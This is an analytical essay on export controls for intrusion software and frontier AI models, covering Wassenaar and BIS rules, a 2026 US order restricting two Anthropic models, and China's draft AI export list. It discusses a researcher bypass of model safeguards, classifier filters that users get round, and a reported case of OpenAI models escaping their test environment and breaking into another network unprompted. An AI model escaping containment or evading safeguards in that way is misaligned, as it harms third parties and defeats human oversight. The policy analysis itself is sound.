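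The last condition, which applies to every destination, makes ACE unavailable if the exporter "knows" or has "reason to know" that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without authorization from the owner, operator or administrator. Read literally, this rules out ACE for nearly every sale of phone spyware for its normal purpose, even to the police of a friendly country, because suspects do not authorize the search of their phones. The seller can still apply for a license, which allows the government to examine the buyer, as supporters of the control wanted in 2013.

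The table shows how this works for two kinds of export when the exporter has no reason to expect misuse, sanctions do not apply and the platform has no encryption functions.

| Recipient | Explanation of an exploit, sent to get a flaw fixed | Penetration-testing platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software company in Germany | No license | No license, under ACE |
| Bank in China | No license | No license, under ACE |
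| Other private company in China | No license | No license if for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Government agency in China | No license | License |
| National incident response team in Israel | No license | No license if for incidents, vulnerability disclosure or investigations |

In the 2022 revision, BIS also closed a loophole by copying the condition on misuse into the encryption exception. Before that, an exporter could have escaped the condition by adding encryption to an intrusion tool and moving it into the encryption entries. BIS declined to write special guidance on when a seller has "reason to know" about unauthorized surveillance and referred exporters to its general advice on screening customers.

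DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called ACE "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports, whereas BIS expected the whole rule to have minimal impact. The law firm seems too pessimistic about sales to private companies in Europe, for which ACE requires little beyond the check on misuse. Its description is much more accurate for companies that sell to customers in China or to Group D governments. Several commenters reasonably found the rule hard to follow. For example, the opening paragraph of the version in force in August 2026, published in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, still cites the wrong paragraph for the condition on misuse.

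BIS forecast 170 additional license applications a year, including 50 for the new intrusion entries, and estimated the cost of the paperwork at $2,520. Symantec alone had expected to need several times as many applications under the 2015 proposal. The forecast of 50 is not much better than a guess, because BIS took the total value of US exports of telecom, computer and information services, estimated how many controlled shipments that would represent, and assumed that 0.03% of them would need an application. One commenter called the cost estimate a gross underestimate, but no commenter offered alternative figures.

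### Which changes did the work

The repair worked mostly by exempting purposes and users, while the technical description hardly changed. The definition of intrusion software is the same as in 2013. The bug report became exempt because of its recipient and purpose, and the patching tool because of the owner's permission. A program that writes exploits still falls under "generation", and a testing framework under "command and control", so their makers depend on ACE or on the encryption rules.

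The main exception is the new verbs, which removed a whole class of tools from the control, including malware sandboxes, regardless of who uses them or why. The verbs also fit one of Ruohonen and Kimppa's recommendations, to use terms already established in the security industry and computer science. "Command and control" is an established term, unlike "intrusion software".

BIS's interpretations also made the control less burdensome. BIS said it would not ask applicants for technical details of their zero-days, which the 2015 proposal might have required. It also explained that a tester who runs software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not exporting it, and that the regulations do not control services. If a payload delivered to a victim's computer is itself intrusion software and can also direct or produce other intrusion software, BIS treats it as intrusion software,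 which these entries do not control. Oddly, this could also exempt an AI agent that an attacker copies onto a victim's machine to spread from there, although the separate rules on military items might still apply.

The rewritten control succeeded by one measure, the number of comments it drew. BIS received 12 on the 2021 rule, compared with hundreds on the 2015 proposal. A shorter comment period, or fatigue after six years, may explain some of the drop, but its size suggests that most of the security industry could accept the new text.

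Exemptions of this kind require exporters to know who they are dealing with. One company warned BIS that having to check a bug hunter's government ties before talking to them would discourage cooperation across borders. BIS agreed that such checks would sometimes be necessary and kept the requirement. Similarly, an American who teaches incident response to a private partner's security staff in a D:1 country can use ACE, but needs a license if officials from that country's government attend and would receive controlled material.

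Ruohonen and Kimppa call the 2017 exemption "a line in the sand", because the same exploit may fall on either side depending on interpretation. They also point out that the definition misses some attacks, because many exploits do not clearly make a program run instructions from outside. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and it is hard to say what separates those commands from the ordinary input that the site passes to its database. The part of the definition about extracting data might still apply, but only if the attack also evades monitoring or defeats a protection. The renegotiation did not close this gap.

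Governments had been through a similar dispute over encryption. In 1998 Wassenaar members extended their controls to strong encryption, meaning encryption with keys above a set length. Within about two years the European Union had abolished encryption export controls among its own members, and the United States had relaxed its controls on exports to them and to several other Western countries. Ruohonen and Kimppa think that in both cases officials involved too few people who understood the technology. Human rights activists almost universally supported free trade in encryption, but many of them campaigned for the control on intrusion software, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation sided with industry. Governments could loosen the encryption control by raising the key length, but the definition of intrusion software contains no number to change, which may be partly why the negotiators turned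 to exemptions.

### The European Union

The EU has had intrusion software on its control list since 2015, according to Hinck. European governments argued less about whether to apply the control than about whether they all applied it the same way, because each member state still decides on its own licenses. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) attributes the EU's speed partly to the number of European companies implicated in abuses after the Arab revolutions.

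In 2021 the EU went further, revising its whole export-control law for dual-use items in Regulation 2021/821. The regulation covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items if they were designed for covert surveillance of people. Exporters need a license for such an item if the authorities warn that it may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter whose own checks reveal this risk must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license. Korzak notes that some reform proposals had given human rights even more weight.

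The EU and US conditions would treat some cases differently. If a state telephone company buys equipment to monitor dissidents on its own network, the US condition on misuse may not apply, because the company operates the network and has authorized the monitoring. The US restriction on government users could still block the sale. The EU condition concerns repression, so it covers this case directly. When police hack a suspect's phone with a proper warrant, the US condition on misuse may apply because the phone's owner has not authorized the hacking, but the EU condition may not, because there may be no human rights violation.

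### Spyware after the control

Sales continued after the EU adopted the control, and Hinck describes further revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, a journalistic investigation, reported that several EU governments had used Pegasus, phone spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, PEGA, which found in 2023 that several governments inside and outside the EU had used Pegasus in violation of EU law. Its findings suggested a need for stronger safeguards, including regulation of spyware within the EU market.

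These findings are better evidence of the reach of export controls than of how well the definition works. Wassenaar controls cover transfers out of a country, but not development, possession or use. When an EU government buys spyware from Israel, Israel decides whether to grant any export license, and the European control doesn't cover how the buyer uses the spyware.

Israel, like China, is outside Wassenaar, but Israeli law adopts the Wassenaar lists automatically. Even so, Hinck reports that Israel substantially cut back its license requirements in 2016, months after trying to define intrusion software more rigorously. According to Korzak, the Israeli controls are less strict than those Wassenaar members agreed to in 2013. Companies can also move their offices to a country with easier rules.

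Korzak draws three lessons. First, governments setting export controls used to balance trade against security, and now also have to weigh human rights and the needs of cyber defenders. Second, such a control can be contentious enough to hold up international progress for years, as the 2015 dispute did, so governments should not rely on a single instrument. Third, the control is inherently limited because it covers only a small subset of spyware, binds only members, and depends on how each member applies it.

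Nobody knows how many harmful sales the control prevented. Scandals reveal sales that went through, but refused licenses and deals that companies never attempted usually leave no public trace. BIS's figures are forecasts, and Korzak calls for governments to collect and release data on applications, approvals and denials so that people can assess the control properly. Ruohonen and Kimppa thought Wassenaar probably couldn't stop the spread of these tools, however it defined them. Later evidence is consistent with their view but doesn't rule out that the control slowed the trade.

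After the delayed rule, the United States added financial sanctions on spyware companies and visa restrictions on people involved in the trade. Both apply to named companies or people, so the government does not have to define the software.

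## Choosing what is controlled: weights, access, outputs or the whole agent

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models by name, much as it sanctions spyware companies. The Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and it published no description of the ability that worried it. A government that names a model must still decide whether to control its weights, access to it, its outputs or the agent built around it. Each choice affects different people and makes different companies responsible for complying.

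### Four things a rule could control

Whoever holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring. A control on weights applies when a laboratory sends the file to a data center abroad, sells a copy or lets a foreign employee open it. A laboratory could comply easily enough, because it should know where the copies are and who can reach them. The United States adopted such a control in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

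In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. But a closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, so export controls on them would restrict the company's foreign staff rather than ordinary users. Those staff might include the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government, and over time the controls would make foreign talent harder to hire. Licensing alone would also do little to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore it, so the government would have to attach security requirements to the licenses it grants.

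Most people who use a closed model never have access to its weights. They send prompts to the developer's servers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. A control on access applies to these users whatever they are doing, so it affects a lawyer drafting a contract as much as someone looking for flaws in a firewall. The developer can comply only if it knows who its users are. This is feasible for a small group of vetted partners but much harder for a public service that is also available through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. With business customers, the developer may know the company but not the employee using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advised both customers and developers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their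 AI users.

A control on outputs would apply only to certain replies, such as a working exploit, and would not affect a lawyer using the same model. But nobody can apply for a license for an answer that does not exist yet, so in practice the developer has to block such answers automatically. Anthropic already does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and stop the ones that look dangerous. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one is less likely to get through. Defenders lose some legitimate help as a result, and some users still find ways around the classifiers.

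An output rule based on the existing US control list would also keep that list's strange gap, where a model's explanation of how to build an exploit might need a license but the finished exploit would not.

The fourth candidate is the assembled agent, with its model, scaffolding, tools and budget of computing time. This comes closest to what breaks into a network, but often no single company could comply with the control, because the laboratory supplies the model and sometimes the scaffolding, while the customer may add the tools and decide how long the agent runs. The intruder who attacked firewalls through the PHP flaws had Claude Code, a separate attack platform and two Chinese models, and was unlikely to ask permission before combining them. A rule could still bind companies that sell finished agents. The existing entry on intrusion platforms probably covers an agent specially designed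 to write exploits, but not a general coding agent that is good at writing them.

Some dangers arise only when a model runs as an agent. In a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in August, five senators describe how OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July and broke into another company's network without any instruction to do so. No foreign user was involved and nobody had moved any weights. A rule on the tools and network connections an agent may have during tests could have applied, but it would have had to be a domestic safety rule because OpenAI was not exporting anything.

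The table applies each control to a US laboratory that keeps its weights private, assuming an export rule with no exemptions.

| Case | Control on weights | Control on access | Control on outputs | Control on agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign engineer at the laboratory opens the weights file | License | License | No license | No license |
| A Canadian lawyer drafts a contract with the model | No license | License | No license | No license |
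| A foreign researcher asks the model for a working exploit | No license | License | License | No license |
| A foreign bank buys a finished agent that tests networks by attacking them | No license | License | License for any exploit it delivers | License |
| An American criminal uses the model at home | No license | No license | No license | No license |

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work. The government had helped test Fable before its release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*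 (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it now needs a license for a specified export, without any public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment. They usually concerned particular buyers, mostly in China, who might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction.

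Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required a license to send the models to any country or release them to any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

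Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had received no specific details and based its understanding of the problem on what officials had told it verbally.

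### The dispute over the bypass

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government and Anthropic drew very different conclusions from this.

Rozenshtein relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they turned to the export control as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The report came from Amazon, which gave it some weight because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone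 call" (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks and named Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments.

Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. It argued that the bypass gave no uplift, meaning it did not let anyone do more than they could without the model. The company later tested other models on the same material. Less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

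Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the material in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have produced. A flaw that a small model can find is too easy to reveal the limits of a much stronger model. A serious bypass would also have unlocked Fable's full ability on difficult code. Anthropic maintained that this one did not, and that no tester had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion because it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

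According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, CAISI's view is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's position, but Anthropic supplied most of that evidence, and in August five senators still called the government's process a "black box".

The two sides were also arguing about outputs, but the order restricted access. Even if Sacks was right about the bypass, the Canadian lawyer's contracts were unrelated to it. A ban on all foreign use could be justified only as a precaution, assuming Anthropic's filters were too weak to distinguish the lawyer from an attacker.

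### How access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, so the partners did not have to sort their staff by nationality, which Anthropic had been unable to do with the public. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the danger depends on who is using the model, because there were few partners and the government could review each one.

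The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. The department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

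The control on access ended with a stricter filter on outputs. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so it hinders defenders and ordinary programmers too.

Anthropic's broader commitments included giving the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It also promised to report significant bypasses quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common way to score the severity of a bypass. Under the draft, severity depends on how far the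 bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still need and how easily others could find the method. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion.

HSF Kramer noticed that, while the controls were in force, Anthropic revised its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The company might therefore be able to obey a similar order without shutting out Americans, but it would have to ask a very large number of people for personal documents or accept what they say about their nationality.

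No court ruled on the order. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Among other things, it argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, but one of its lawyers complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

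### The legal basis for the order

One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorizes the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2). Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. That is a reasonable account of how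 such letters normally work, but it does not clearly settle whether Commerce can skip section 4817's process when it relies on that section's powers.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing such a risk, but they found no precedent for using this provision to cover every foreign person in the world. The government's best reply is probably that Anthropic could not tell a Canadian lawyer from a Chinese intelligence officer using a false name. That difficulty is real, but it also applies to Americans' accounts, which an intelligence officer could borrow or buy and which the order did not cover.

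Both provisions concern exports and similar transfers, so the order also depends on whether someone who uses a model remotely has received an export. A foreigner inside the United States has received a deemed export only if Anthropic has "released" technology or source code to them.

BIS's past statements support the critics. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's essay applies this to Fable, whose users send prompts and get answers but never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS also issued advisory opinions on cloud services in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies have relied on them since. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarizes the agency's position that a company does not export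 software by letting foreigners use it on its American server, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive code, a license key or controlled technology.

Commerce might respond that AI models are different because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. If enough answers let a rival reproduce part of the model, then access does transfer something. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can partly reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive for single users but less so for an organized campaign of millions of questions, and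 the order did not distinguish between the two.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could argue in its defense that the regulations exempt software already widely available to the public. This seems to conflict with the critics' main argument. If using Fable over the internet does not release the model to anyone, it is hard to see how the same use publishes it.

Rozenshtein also raises the theory that the controlled item could be the model's answer. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other items, and an answer that explains how to carry out a cyberattack could qualify. The answer is clearly released, because it reaches the user. The cloud opinions would not prevent this reading, because they do not protect a service that hands over controlled technology. But the theory fits poorly with Lutnick's letter, which named the models and did not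 mention particular answers or identify any controlled item that such answers would help someone develop or use. A worldwide ban on access also goes far beyond the existing control on know-how for exploits, which has exemptions that, together with License Exception ACE, let most private users in friendly countries receive that know-how without a license.

It is also unclear whether the models themselves count as technology under the regulations. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but it was not written with AI in mind.

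Other laws would not have fitted much better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, covers some cloud services, but it bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Rozenshtein considered the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face. Based on the evidence since then, the framework looks solid for weights and arguable for certain outputs, but weak for ordinary use of a model, which the order stopped.

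### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS this power explicitly. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign persons who use a controlled item over a network, including the internet. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where a companion bill had been waiting since December, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill was still pending at the end of June, and it will lapse if it is not law when this Congress ends in January 2027.

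The bill is some evidence that BIS lacks the power already, as critics of the June order argue, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may have. Even as law, the bill would cover remote access only to items subject to export controls, and BIS would still have to specify which models it meant and which users needed a license.

BIS has dealt with remote access to chips by controlling the export of the chips themselves. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license to export advanced chips to overseas data centers that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS therefore did not have to treat each remote session as an export. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud services without overturning it. Five months after the order against Anthropic, BIS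 had thus not made its broad reading of access a general rule.

The same approach would not work as well for AI models. A chip has to cross a border before a foreign data center can rent it out, but Anthropic can serve a user in Berlin from a computer in the United States without shipping anything.

### An order with no definition

Companies and researchers could point out flaws in BIS's proposed definition in 2015 before anyone had to comply with it. In 2026 the objections came after Anthropic had switched the models off. Most of the objectors had not seen the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, and they had no technical wording to test. The four House members had to ask whether the capability that worried Commerce was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard.

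Naming products has some advantages. Nobody had to wonder whether the order covered debuggers or penetration-testing frameworks, as they had with the control on intrusion software in 2015. Commerce could also act within hours, while the earlier control took years to reach US law. If a model on public sale did give attackers a dangerous new ability, even a 60-day comment period would be too long.

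But an order that names a model covers all of its uses, and in that respect this one was much broader than the 2015 proposal. It also lacked the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response that negotiators had added in 2017. This made it too broad. Until 26 June, a security team in Germany could not use Mythos 5 even to fix a flaw in its own software. The order was also too narrow, because it left available other models, including one from China, that Anthropic found could produce the same exploit demonstration.

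Without a stated standard, outsiders also could not tell whether Commerce was responding to the model or to the company. Relations between the administration and Anthropic had broken down earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Neither the dispute nor the reports prove that the order was retaliation, but a published standard would have made the suspicion much easier to check.

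Kessler defended the flexible approach, telling the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary review process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The five senators accepted that the government may have been responding to real security concerns. They asked it to explain how it would distinguish between isolated bypasses, fixable flaws and abilities that create unacceptable risk, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal.

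As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place the models of concern in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that do not yet have their own entry. The entry would be public and apply to every developer. To write it, BIS would have to state which technical features bring a model under control, which it did not have to do in June.

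## Describing the capability: where attack and defense can be told apart

In October 2026 China's government published a list of AI technologies to control, two of them for hacking, and allowed a month for public comment. The US Commerce Department had avoided writing such a list in June. Anyone drafting one can define the dangerous capability by the technique the software uses, the purpose it was built for, the content of a user's request, how much an agent does on its own and at what scale, or whether the target's owner agreed. Each definition captures a real difference between attackers and defenders but misclassifies at least one fairly ordinary case.

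### China's draft of October 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. It proposes adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad, and they need a license for restricted ones.

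The draft would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and for mutating it, which means rewriting it so that it does the same job but antivirus software no longer recognizes it. The draft would only restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for discovering vulnerabilities. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, the ministry's reasoning is that malicious-code technology could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defense industry or core government systems, and that non-state groups might get hold of it.

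The draft is mostly about who owns and holds a technology. Exporters have to register a deal if it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or puts its owner under foreign control. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, connects this to Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus developed its product in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026.

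The registration duty began on the day of publication, but the list was open for comment until 15 November. China therefore chose a middle course between the open consultation of 2015 and the immediate order against Anthropic. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

A ministry spokesperson explained how the draft would treat the different ways Chinese AI reaches foreign users, in answers published by the state broadcaster 央视新闻 as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

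| How a restricted AI model or technology reaches foreign users | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Customers use the model through an API, an app or a website | Not an export of the model technology |
| Customers run a lightweight version on their own devices | Not an export of the model technology |
| The company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export, but automatic licensing may apply |
| A customer abroad installs the model on local servers | An export |
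| The company releases the technology as open source | An export, with automatic licensing |
| The technology is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the control |

The spokesperson's answer on API access was about large models in general. It depended on whether restricted technology leaves China, and that test would presumably give the same result for a service that scans a customer's code for flaws. A bank in Frankfurt could then use a Chinese vulnerability-finding service without a license, and so could a criminal there. The US order of June 2026, by contrast, restricted remote use by foreigners.

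A company would need a license to sell a vulnerability-finding agent privately to one trustworthy foreign bank, but the open-source rules would let it release the same agent to the whole world with approval that the ministry describes as close to immediate. There is a case for this, since a public tool at least reaches defenders as well as attackers, and the ministry wants to support open-source development. But the restriction on vulnerability discovery then applies only to companies that prefer to keep their technology private.

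The draft does not name GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and its exclusion for public technology would leave out the model's weights, which have been publicly available since late August. GLM-5.3 performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an exploit test that Anthropic ran. It completed a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

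### By technique

Defining a capability by technique is attractive because an engineer can check, for example, whether a program writes exploits without knowing who is using it or what they intend. The Wassenaar definition of 2013 took this approach, but the problem was that defenders use the same techniques.

China's draft sorts techniques by how much defenders need them, in an attempt to avoid this problem. The ministry would allow exports under license of techniques for searching for vulnerabilities, which is everyday defensive work, and ban exports of techniques for producing malware, which is mostly useful to attackers. This improves on the 2015 US proposal, which put every tool for generating intrusion software in the same entry.

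The split between restricted and prohibited entries is hard to apply to test exploits. An agent that searches code for flaws usually confirms them by writing an exploit and running it on a test machine. If a test exploit counts as malicious code, the agent moves from the restricted entry to the prohibited one just when it is most useful to a maintainer.

If test exploits instead do not count as malicious code, a company can export an exploit generator as long as its payload is harmless, and the buyer can swap in a harmful one. Neither reading is satisfactory, because "malicious" describes what somebody intends to do with the code.

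Mutation has the same problem, because it also has legitimate uses. Antivirus companies alter captured malware to see whether their products still catch it, and penetration testers disguise their tools. Makers of commercial software scramble their programs to keep competitors from copying them.

The names of its two cyber entries suggest that the Chinese draft still has the problem of 2013, now concentrated in the single word "malicious". The practical harm to defenders would probably be smaller than under the 2015 proposal, because foreign defenders could still use Chinese services remotely and download whatever is public. But the harm would be greater for a private transfer of technology that someone classes as malicious, because a ban leaves no license to apply for. The spokesperson's examples of exports that qualify for automatic licensing include joint research using foreign resources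 and work on international standards, but not vulnerability disclosure or incident response, which Wassenaar members exempted in 2017.

A rule based on technique would also cover much of the security industry's work on agents. Of the 113 agentic security systems in one survey, 60 were offensive or dual-use.

### By design purpose

A maker usually knows what it built a product for, and a regulator can find evidence of that purpose in the maker's contracts and advertising. A test of purpose also leaves out general coding agents, which can write exploits but aren't sold for that. The Wassenaar text partly used this idea in the phrase "specially designed".

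Another entry in the Chinese draft relies more heavily on purpose. As worded in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), it would prohibit the export of high-performance agents specially or mainly used for highly sensitive settings such as critical information infrastructure, the defense industry and core government work. The phrase "mainly used" makes the test depend on actual use as well as intended use. An agent that starts out uncontrolled could therefore become prohibited because its customers changed, even if its code stayed the same.

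This entry concerns where an agent works and doesn't separate attack from defense. An agent built to protect China's power grid would seem to fit it at least as well as one built to break into another country's grid. That makes sense if the aim is to keep knowledge of sensitive domestic systems from spreading abroad, but it would be a poor model for a rule about hacking.

Attackers can also easily reuse a tool built for defense. In late October 2026, the developer Timo Zhang released Blind LLM Agents, a tool meant to stop AI models from taking apart commercial software and copying what it does. CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026) reports that over the next few weeks, security researchers at SentinelLabs identified 210 files that matched the tool's traces on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. At least five antivirus engines flagged 32 of them as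 malicious. Two files were disguised as a SentinelOne security product and were very likely variants of Kremlin, a Brazilian toolkit for stealing from bank accounts.

The damage was limited, since antivirus engines still caught both disguised files, and an AI agent that knew the tool's tricks worked out the core behavior of one without running it. The two files also looked like tests, which suggests that malware authors were trying the tool rather than relying on it. But a definition based on purpose would have correctly excluded Blind LLM Agents from controls when it was released, because Zhang apparently built it to protect software.

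General models are an even harder case, because developers do not deliberately design some of their abilities. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities advanced faster than it expected during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A regulator would learn little about what such a model can do by asking what it was designed for.

Some people also want to build offensive agents for defensive reasons. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that filters and refusals cannot stop attackers who run open-weight models or get around a company's safeguards, so defenders need to develop offensive skill themselves. The paper would confine such agents to audited practice networks, release them in stages, and use what they learn to train agents that only defend. It makes a strong case that filters are weak.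 It is less clear that the resulting agents would be limited to defense, since an agent that has learned to recognize and prove flaws has learned much of what an attacker needs. The offensive agents would still be built for a defensive purpose, so a rule based only on purpose would not restrict where they could be used.

### By the content of the request

AI companies already decide request by request whether a model should answer, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to make that decision on the technical substance of the request instead of its topic or the user's stated intent. It uses five dimensions:

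- how directly the answer would contribute to an offensive action
- how much harm that action could do
- how technically complex the task is
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users can be expected to ask for such a thing

Under the framework, each organization decides how much weight to give each dimension, so a public chatbot and a service for security firms could apply the same analysis and refuse different requests. For requests like those in the PHP case, the dimensions might apply roughly as follows.

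| Request | Contribution to an attack | Possible harm | Complexity | Benefit to defenders | Frequency among legitimate users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain how address space layout randomization works | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Check this PHP function for flaws | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Write an exploit for this flaw that works with standard protections on | High | High | High | High | Low |
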